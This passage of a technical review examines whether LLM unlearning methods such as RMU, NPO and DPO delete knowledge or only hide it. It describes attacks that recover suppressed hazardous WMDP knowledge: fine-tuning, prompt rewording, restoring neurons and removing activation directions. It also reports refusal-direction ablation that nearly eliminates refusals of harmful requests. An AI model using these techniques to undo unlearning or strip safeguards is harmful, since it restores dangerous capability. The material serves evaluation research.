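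The spillover can be severe. When RAb removed the five-example direction, Qwen2.5-7B's score with five examples fell from 81.8% to 1.4%. RAd with a refusal vector made Llama-3-8B refuse all the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. RAb with the same vector reduced the model's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer who published such a model as "unlearned", with its WMDP and MMLU scores, could have changed its behaviour in ways that neither score measures.

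As a check, the experimenters added the truthfulness vector to the activations of the original models at run time, without training. Truthfulness rose as before, but WMDP accuracy either stayed the same or fell together with MMLU. The vector alone can therefore produce the side effect of higher truthfulness, but selective forgetting requires training the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that even this training may only hide the knowledge.

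## Whether the knowledge is deleted or hidden

If an unlearned model produces a fact again without being retaught it, its weights must have held the fact all along. Most of the evidence from such recoveries indicates that RMU hides knowledge rather than deleting it. The evidence for deletion comes mainly from tests that recovered nothing.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give deletion an exact definition. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if and only if

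$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who examined the unlearned weights with unlimited skill could then do no better than toss a coin. A successful recovery proves that $I$ is above zero, but no experiment can prove that it is zero. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

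The available tests differ in how much a positive or negative result means:

| Test | If the right answer comes back | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | The knowledge still reaches the output for some inputs | Another prompt may work |
| Comparing the probabilities of whole answers | The model still favours the right answer, even if it would never write it | Noise may drown the preference |
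| Training a probe, a small classifier, on the activations | The model still computes the answer at that layer | The weights may hold knowledge that the model no longer uses |
| Undoing part of the change inside the model | The rest of the network can still produce the answer | The experimenter may have undone the wrong part |
| Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts themselves | Little, unless a model that never knew them learns more slowly | The method may only have made fine-tuning harder |
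| Fine-tuning on other forgotten facts | The weights held the answer, if the other facts give no clue to it | Unlearning may have hidden each fact separately |

### Testing on facts the attacker never had

The fifth test in the table is the most obvious way to look for hidden knowledge. An experimenter fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and counts the steps it needs to recover them. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. Any model can learn a list of facts, so quick recovery could mean that the facts were hidden or that they were easy to learn.

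They therefore divide the forgotten facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$. The developer makes the model unlearn both. The attacker gets the weights and the facts in $T$, fine-tunes the model on those facts, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. Suppose a model has unlearned the genres of Montenegro and hundreds of other invented authors. Fine-tuning on the other authors' genres can't teach the model that Montenegro writes historical fiction. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, fine-tuning it to state some of them may remove that tendency for all of them.

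This works only if the facts are independent. Several WMDP questions relied on the same information and others tested skills rather than facts, so Deeb and Roger filtered the data set. They also used the years of major events in the 20th century, and groups of MMLU subjects with little in common. Each data set had 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The unlearning used plain sentences while the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format.

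They applied three methods to Llama-3-8B. One was RMU. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The third method simply trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they allowed accuracy on the retained material to fall by at most 5% of its original value. They then measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

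For facts Llama had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The original model gets the same extra training so that any general benefit of practising the question format affects both numbers in the ratio.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which recovers 36.6 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%. Most of the knowledge therefore still came back. With two test sets of 157 questions each, the margin of error is at most about 5.5 points, far too small to explain the result.

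Deeb and Roger tried stronger unlearning on the historical dates. They made RMU's retain term so weak that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't be what prevents RMU from deleting its target. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had published, which rules out the possibility that their results came from implementing RMU badly.

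Facts that a model learned only in a later round of fine-tuning may be easier for some methods to delete. Deeb and Roger taught Llama randomly generated birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training on $T$. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is about what we would expect from a model that never learned them, so these two methods may have deleted the facts. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts shortly before unlearning them, could therefore make some methods look more thorough than they would be on older knowledge. This comparison rests on a single data set.

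A failure to recover anything would be less informative, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the rest. To see how serious this weakness is, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the facts it had unlearned. They taught birth years to the lower half of its layers until it scored 98%, froze that half, and then unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the upper half. Accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birth years and 82% on others of the same kind, so the hiding was fairly selective. Fine-tuning on $T$ raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%. The test can therefore detect some selective hiding, although Deeb and Roger caution that naturally hidden facts may behave differently.

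It also can't show whether unlearning has removed a skill, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing code or planning an experiment into hundreds of independent items. The 88% applies only to recall of facts, so it doesn't measure what RMU does to expertise in virology as a whole.

### Neurons that mask an answer

Deleting knowledge and masking it can produce the same output probabilities. Suppose some parts of a network together contribute $+0.3$ to the probability of "Historical Fiction". Deletion would reduce that contribution to zero, while masking would leave it unchanged and make other parts contribute $-0.3$. If later training weakened the masking, the answer would come back.

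Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such masking. They call each entry in a layer's internal vectors a neuron, and estimate its influence on an answer as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value and $P$ is the probability of the answer. The derivative is the amount by which $P$ would change per unit of $h$. A neuron with a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.05 has an influence of $+0.1$. If the derivative were $-0.05$, the influence would be $-0.1$, and the neuron would be holding the answer back.

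Yang and colleagues compared the supporting and suppressing influences before and after unlearning. In most cases, the suppressing influence grew much more than the supporting influence fell. They call the neurons responsible for the added suppression "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the attention parts that determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, so the model may have lost the link between a person's name and the fact rather than the fact itself.

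The formula captures only the effect of small changes, so it only estimates a neuron's influence. It is also biased toward finding deletion, because the derivative is proportional to $P$. Any method that makes an answer less likely therefore tends to shrink the supporting influence, even if the knowledge remains. The growth of the suppressing influence is more convincing evidence than the decline of the supporting influence.

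To check the interpretation, Yang and colleagues retrained unlearned models that had 3 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of questions about celebrities, each with three options. They fine-tuned each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the others, or fine-tuned it on 1,000 unrelated instructions. They used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero. The table gives the highest accuracy during retraining:

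| Method | Llama-3.2, 10% | Llama-3.2, 30% | Llama-3.2, unrelated | Qwen-2.5, 10% | Qwen-2.5, 30% | Qwen-2.5, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
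| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

Yang and colleagues go too far in treating nearly all of these increases as recovered knowledge. Because of how they selected the questions, accuracy starts at zero, but a model that knew nothing would get up to a third of them right just by changing its guesses. RMU's scores of 14.3% and 23.8% after unrelated training are below that level, so they aren't evidence of hidden knowledge. Its scores after training on other forgotten questions are all above a third, and the 75.5% is far above it. The tests also seem to have had only about 20 questions, because several scores, such as 52.6% (10/19) and 42.1% (8/19), match fractions of 19.

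The results on TOFU's invented authors are clearer, because a model can't guess facts about people who don't exist. For Llama-3.2, RMU lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones from 90% to 14%. Training on a tenth of the forgotten facts brought the overlap on the others back to 88%. After gradient difference, the overlap was 19%, and the same training raised it only to 45%. In the birth-year experiment, recently learned facts were also easier to recover after RMU than after gradient difference.

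SSIUU, in the last row of the table, is Yang and colleagues' own method. It runs gradient difference and adds a penalty for changing the influence of neurons that already count against the answer, which pushes the training to weaken the neurons that support it instead. All its scores in the table are below a third, and on the invented authors the overlap rose only from 18% to between 32% and 38%. These results are compatible with deletion, but the model was small and each forget set was only a few per cent of its benchmark. Yang and colleagues also used the same kind of influence measure in the training and in showing that the method worked.

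Suppressing an answer too strongly can also reveal that the model still encodes it. Yang and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into word probabilities and checked how often the right answer was more probable than a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, this would happen 50% of the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it happened about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, so the model still encoded which answer was right. After unlearning with SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

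### Twenty-three published checkpoints

The broadest test so far covers 23 model checkpoints that other groups had released as unlearned. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, published it in November 2026. They used WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, according to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site. On the standard test, the checkpoints' accuracy had fallen toward the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

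Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters from the test and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct text still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

They also found two patterns that might explain the low scores. The methods that do best on the standard test behave like a backdoor. According to Infobae, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, and stay weak on other text. These neurons produce noise that disrupts the computation of the answer without removing the knowledge. This closely matches the flooded residual stream that an informal 2024 study found in the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU.

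Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance, which is meant to withstand later fine-tuning) work differently. Models trained with them appear to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the final layer. A fuller press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that these methods strengthen neurons that were already active on every kind of text, by a factor of 3 to 50, and by several hundred in TAR. That would explain why the damage extends to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

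Two interventions support the view that the knowledge is still there. In several checkpoints, returning a few dozen neurons (one of the models has about 460,000) to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on the choice of neurons.

Unlearning shifts a model's activations in one overall direction when the model reads a cybersecurity question. In the other intervention, Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction in checkpoints made with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. 凤凰网 reports that the share of questions on which the right answer came first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

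RMU's predecessor was also called CUT. The two are very probably the same method, since both add one long vector to the activations, although the press accounts don't give the name in full. If they are the same, this is close to a direct result about representation misdirection.

The K-FADE and CUT figures also suggest that 14 is an underestimate. Before the intervention, the right answer ranked first on fewer than half the questions. If the percentages refer to the same questions as the main count, these checkpoints were among the nine that seemed to have lost the knowledge, yet removing one direction restored most of the answers. Comparing answer texts can therefore miss hidden knowledge too.

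The count of 14 also calls for some caution, because a model that had never studied cybersecurity would still rank some right answers first. A correct option is often recognizable by its wording, and Shone and Dunlap may have selected for such questions by counting only those the original model got right. A control model that never learned the subject would show how much this matters. Recognizable wording can't easily explain the results of the two interventions, though, because the questions were worded the same before and after.

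The count also does not directly measure how dangerous the checkpoints are. Ranking the right answer above three others is much easier than helping someone carry out an attack, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the checkpoints could do that. They examined public research models rather than Anthropic's commercial systems. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that the study does not prove complete deletion impossible, since its results apply to particular models and methods.

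### Why letters and whole answers can disagree

An earlier study, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict these findings. It tested whether changing the prompt could recover forgotten biology in eight kinds of unlearned model. The models were given WMDP's biology questions in many forms, including as conversations, as poems, in translation, without technical terms, and after passages of irrelevant text. RMU's scores hardly changed on these questions or on a short version of MMLU, so its robustness was not a result of general damage. Irrelevant text in another language raised the accuracy of ELM, the method that aims for fluent ignorance, from about 30% to 57.3%, most of the way to the original Zephyr's 66.5%. Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge more robustly than ELM.

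TAR and three other methods also withstood the rewording, but they had lost general ability. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts did expose information that counted as forgotten under standard tests.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether models seem to lack knowledge only because they don't answer in the required format. They counted an answer as well formatted if the model's next token was A, B, C or D. Only 40% of RMU's answers were well formatted, and about 40% of those were right. They scored the other 60% at 25%, the accuracy of guessing, which gives an overall accuracy of $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 25 = 31\%$. They also scored the questions in WMDP's usual way, by the logits of the four letters. The two kinds of score agreed closely across methods, so forcing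 a model to pick a letter revealed little knowledge that was missing from its output.

However, RMU's well-formatted answers are 15 points above guessing, so the model could answer some questions better than others. One explanation is that some prompts trigger the disruption less strongly, and on those the model follows the format and recalls more. Jang and colleagues take this result as some evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge at the output. That fits poorly with their conclusion that formatting hides little knowledge.

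The two studies probably differ mainly because both of Jang and colleagues' scores depend on answer letters. To choose a letter, a model has to work out the answer, find the matching option in the prompt, and carry that option's letter to the end of the text. A long irrelevant vector in the residual stream can break any of these steps. When whole answers are compared, the model can skip the matching and needs only a slight preference for the right words.

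In the Montenegro question, the options are romance (A), historical fiction (B), science fiction (C) and self-help (D). A disrupted model might give the four letters logits of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1, so the program records A, which is wrong. The same model might give the texts of the four options length-corrected probabilities of 0.001, 0.004, 0.0008 and 0.0005, which puts historical fiction first by a factor of four.

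When a program scores a complete answer, it gives the model the answer's words one by one, so the model never has to continue from its own garbled text. The ranking can therefore show that the model prefers one answer to another, even if that preference could never produce a readable sentence.

Whole-answer scores have weaknesses of their own. A common phrase can score higher than a rare technical term whatever the question is, and an option such as "all of the above" makes little sense without the list of options. A model can therefore do well when scored on answer letters and badly when scored on full answer texts. The two studies also covered different subjects and different sets of checkpoints, so they don't contradict each other even where their conclusions sound opposed. Jang and colleagues showed that RMU resists rewording, but not that it removes the knowledge from the weights.

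Jang and colleagues' probes don't show whether the knowledge is deleted or hidden either. They trained small classifiers to read the right answer from Zephyr's activations at each layer, and after RMU the classifiers found nothing useful. But a probe can only detect what the model computes on a given prompt. If RMU disrupts the activations at layer 7, later layers may never compute the answer, even though their weights are unchanged. Deeb and Roger make the same point, noting that people have jailbroken RMU models on which probes fail. Probes should work better on models that compute an answer and suppress it in late layers, and they did succeed on ELM after the irrelevant text brought its knowledge back.

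### Looking for suppression in the geometry of activations

All the successful recoveries required an attack or an edit, and each works against some methods and not others. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a cheaper check that involves neither. They ask a model questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter, then ask the same questions with the identifying names replaced. For question $i$, with activation $h(q_i)$, they compute

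$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \text{average of } h \text{ over the anonymized versions}.$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel the effects of grammar and phrasing, leaving only what the name contributes. The hypothesis is that the differences point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues divide the questions into ten batches and find the average direction of each. They then take

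$$1 - \text{average of } \cos^2$$

over all pairs of directions. For two directions with a cosine of 0.8 the score is 0.36, and for two perpendicular ones it is 1. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The score was higher for the invented authors in every model, by 0.69 on average, which is a very large gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

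Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world and tend to share a small set of names, so replacing those names could shift the activations in a similar direction across questions, even in a model with no knowledge of them. The questions about invented authors involve several unrelated people, so a fairer comparison would use one invented world with recurring names. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that substituting names could introduce artefacts of this general kind, although they chose similar-looking replacements to limit them.

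They then applied gradient ascent, DPO, two versions of NPO, and RMU to three models. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B produced answers that had no overlap with the correct ones, yet it left the scatter nearly unchanged. RMU shifted the pattern more but did not erase it. Both results fit the view that the knowledge is suppressed rather than deleted. They are also what one would expect, since gradient ascent acts on the output and RMU acts on the activations.

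The measure is much worse at predicting whether an attack will succeed. Peleg and colleagues tried four kinds of attack and correlated their success with the geometry. When the attacker put examples in the prompt, more scatter went with less recovery (rank correlation $-0.51$). For attacks that steer the activations directly, more scatter on a related measure went with more recovery ($+0.48$). For GCG, an automated search for jailbreak strings, the correlation was $+0.45$. No measure was reliable for the fourth attack, which tests whether a text was in the training data.

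The sign of the correlation depends on the attack, so the same reading can suggest safety from one attacker and danger from another. A correlation of about 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The forecast was most dependable for the attack with examples in the prompt, but that attack recovered almost nothing on average from any of the models, so the measure was forecasting small differences in a small effect. Peleg and colleagues recommend the measure as a screening step before resource-intensive attacks. An unchanged pattern after unlearning is a reasonable warning sign, but a scattered pattern doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

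### What real deletion would require

A study of individual neurons, which appeared alongside Shone and Dunlap's, shows why deletion is difficult. According to 凤凰网, the researchers tried to remove 18 single facts from a model, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. When they disabled the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, rather than giving no answer or producing gibberish. A person with partial knowledge would guess in roughly the same way, but an RMU model would reply quite differently.

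The model also uses the same neurons for other facts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, pushing the output toward the word "John" each time. A method that deleted everything involved in answering the first kind of question would also damage the model's answers to the second.

According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think such overlaps mean that a method which truly erased dangerous knowledge might do badly on today's tests, because it would also harm the related knowledge that those tests require a model to keep. If they are right, choosing methods by a low WMDP score and a high MMLU score favours methods that hide knowledge selectively. They suggest separating dangerous material from the rest during training, so that nobody has to disentangle it afterwards.

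Full deletion may also be more than safety requires. Deeb and Roger accept that a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while its weights still held the knowledge. But they object that in practice nobody can try every jailbreak, and that automated attacks had made RMU look safer than it proved to be against people who wrote their prompts by hand.

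## How preference-based removal works

The loss in preference-based removal depends only on the probabilities of a model's answers, so training can use any change to the weights that makes a forgotten answer less likely. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that NPO does this largely by suppressing the answer near the final layer. NPO was developed to fix a simpler method, gradient ascent.

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

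Ordinary training teaches a model the answer $y$ to a question $x$ by raising $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

in the hope that running the training backwards will lead to a model that never saw the data.

This loss has no lower limit. If "Historical Fiction" has a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about $-6.9$. At one in a million it is $-13.8$, and every further thousandfold drop lowers it by 6.9. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

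The strength of each update makes this worse. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$. Gradient ascent pushes $p$ toward 0, so the updates are strongest once the model has forgotten, whereas in ordinary training they fade as the model learns and $p$ approaches 1. The damage also spreads, because every other subject depends on the same weights and the forget answers are whole sentences full of common words.

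In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on TOFU's invented authors and found that the model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse. The model's forget quality, the p-value from comparing it with a model never trained on those authors, rose briefly and then dropped. When asked who the first US president was, the model output "narr narr narr" and so on. When they added a loss that rewards correct answers on the retain set, the model output George Washington's name, followed by "narrated by narrative narrator".

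Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the harm during training. At each step they took the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning loss and the model's ordinary loss on some data. A negative value means the update makes the model worse on that data. With gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU, the value for the forget set fell to about $-350{,}000$, and the value for other data fell with it on a similar scale. The harm was greatest in the layers near the input.

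They blame a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, which grows as a token becomes less likely. This is only part of the explanation, because the gradient of $p$ itself shrinks in proportion to $p$ and cancels the growth at the logits. The updates therefore don't explode, but they don't fade as the token becomes less likely either. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's term by $p^{\alpha}$, so that tokens the model has already forgotten have little effect. WGA considerably reduced the damage to other data, but it doesn't teach the model to write anything in place of the answer. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, a method of the same name produced almost unreadable output.

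### DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO to make chatbots give answers that people prefer, without the reinforcement learning previously required. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict a reward $r$ for each answer, then trained the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying far from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best possible chatbot under this arrangement has a known formula, which can be solved for the reward:

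$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x .$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. If the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the last term cancels and no reward model is necessary. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

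For unlearning, $y_l$ is the answer to be forgotten, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $y_w$ is usually a refusal. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) lists several refusals, including "I'm not well-versed in that subject." So the model learns to give a refusal like this when asked what Carmen Montenegro writes.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so a model can lower it substantially just by learning the refusal. Suppose the refusal's log-probability rises from $-40$ to $-2$ while that of the answer to be forgotten stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 3.8, and the factor $1 - \sigma$, which scales the updates, falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. Training then almost stops, even though the answer to be forgotten is as probable as before.

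Refusals also spread to questions outside the forget set, because the same few sentences are correct for every forget question and it is easiest for the model to learn to use them widely. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, the DPO model answered the question about the first president with "I don't know that", even though its training included a retain loss.

### NPO and its gradient weight

A forget set supplies only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the $y_w$ term from DPO and kept the rest, which gives the loss for negative preference optimization:

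$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Unlike gradient ascent's loss, the preference-based loss can't fall below zero. It starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, or 13.9 for $\beta = 0.1$, and approaches zero as the answer becomes much less likely than in the reference model.

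Differentiating the loss gives gradient ascent's gradient, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}} .$$

At the start $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $W = 1$ and the first update is exactly gradient ascent's. Suppose the log-probability of an answer has then fallen by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and $W = 2 \times 0.135 / 1.135 \approx 0.24$. For an answer of 20 tokens, a fall of 20 means that each token has become about 2.7 times less likely on average. The table gives the weight for other cases:

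| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

As $\beta$ shrinks, NPO turns into gradient ascent. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $\log(1 + (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta})$ is approximately $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives

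$$L_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] .$$

Only the middle term, $L_{\text{GA}}$, depends on the weights of the model being trained. A very large $\beta$ has the opposite drawback, because the updates shrink before the model has forgotten much.

### Why collapse is slower

Zhang and colleagues proved how much the fading weight helps in a simple setting, two-class logistic regression. Their theorem assumes that the forget examples have little in common and are no more numerous than the model's parameters. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent, the model's distance from its starting point is proportional to $t$. With NPO, the distance grows only like $\log t$, which is why they say that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly.

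As a simplified comparison, suppose every gradient-ascent step lowers an answer's log-probability by 1, and every NPO step lowers it by $W$. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 and NPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the totals are 10,000 and about 76. NPO still never stops lowering it, so the theorem guarantees only that collapse is slower. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, where the forget examples share nearly all their vocabulary and grammar.

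Measurements on language models agree with it, at least in direction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that NPO at $\beta = 1$ harmed other data thousands of times less than gradient ascent did. It also had a much weaker effect on the forget set, but they judge that the benefit outweighed the harm at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$.

### The original TOFU results

NPO's reputation comes from experiments done in 2024. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on data about all the invented authors, then applied 12 methods for ten passes over the forget set. Besides NPO, they tried gradient ascent, DPO and KTO (another preference method that doesn't need pairs), most of them both with and without a term to protect retained knowledge. They also trained a model directly on "I don't know" answers. The comparison did not include RMU.

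They scored the model's remaining performance with TOFU's "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. This mean is close to zero if any of the nine numbers is.

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, several methods exceeded the forget-quality threshold of 0.05, and three versions of NPO came close to the maximum of 1. At 5%, only versions of NPO exceeded the threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that exceeded it and kept most of the model's utility. It remained the only one above the threshold at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 with the usual weight on the retain loss and higher with five times that weight. With a weight of 12, it exceeded the threshold even at 90%, and utility stayed above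 0.55, compared with about 0.62 before unlearning.

Protecting retained knowledge unexpectedly improved forgetting too. In the 10% forgetting test, forget quality rose as the weight of the retain loss went from 0 to 2, then fell when the weight reached 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it, so the model behaves like one that never saw the authors.

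The printed samples mostly look sensible. One forget question is about the occupations of Ji-Yeon Park's parents, who were an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. The NPO model answered that the father was a blacksmith and the mother a midwife. The DPO model answered that it didn't know about that subject, and gradient ascent produced "narr narr narr". But the NPO model also changed the author's name to Ji-Yeong. Forget quality can't detect this kind of error because it measures only probabilities.

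The comparison may have been unfair to DPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran only at $\beta = 0.1$. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) tuned every method, and their version of DPO with refusals reached a forget quality of 0.37 at 10%, well above the threshold.

Other groups also found greater damage from NPO. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that NPO reduced the model's utility by 17% on average across the three standard forget sets. It evaluated each method at its highest forget quality, which may not be where a developer would stop.

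The results have not carried over well to newer models. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, ran NPO on Llama-3.1-8B and measured a forget quality of 0.81 at 1%, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. On two smaller Llama models, it was 0.00 at both 5% and 10%.

### SimNPO: removing the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces some of NPO's faults to the reference model. Because $W = 1$ for every example at the start, NPO behaves like gradient ascent during the first pass over the data, when it does much of its damage. It also treats all examples alike at that stage, however hard they are to forget. On 5% of TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers, 0.58 for the shorter half, and close to zero for the answers the model had memorized most strongly.

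Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The margin $\gamma$ demands a further drop in probability. Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero, because larger values can speed up the loss of utility. The gradient weight then becomes

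$$W' = \frac{2\,\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|} .$$

With $\beta = 1$ and an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.8, the first factor is $1.6/1.8 \approx 0.89$, so the weight is 0.18 for an answer of 5 tokens and 0.02 for one of 40. If the typical probability is only 0.2, the first factor is 0.33. From the first step, SimNPO therefore gives more weight to short answers and to answers the model assigns high probability. Because the gradient of a long answer is a sum over more tokens, dividing by length gives each answer roughly equal influence, whereas in NPO long answers have more.

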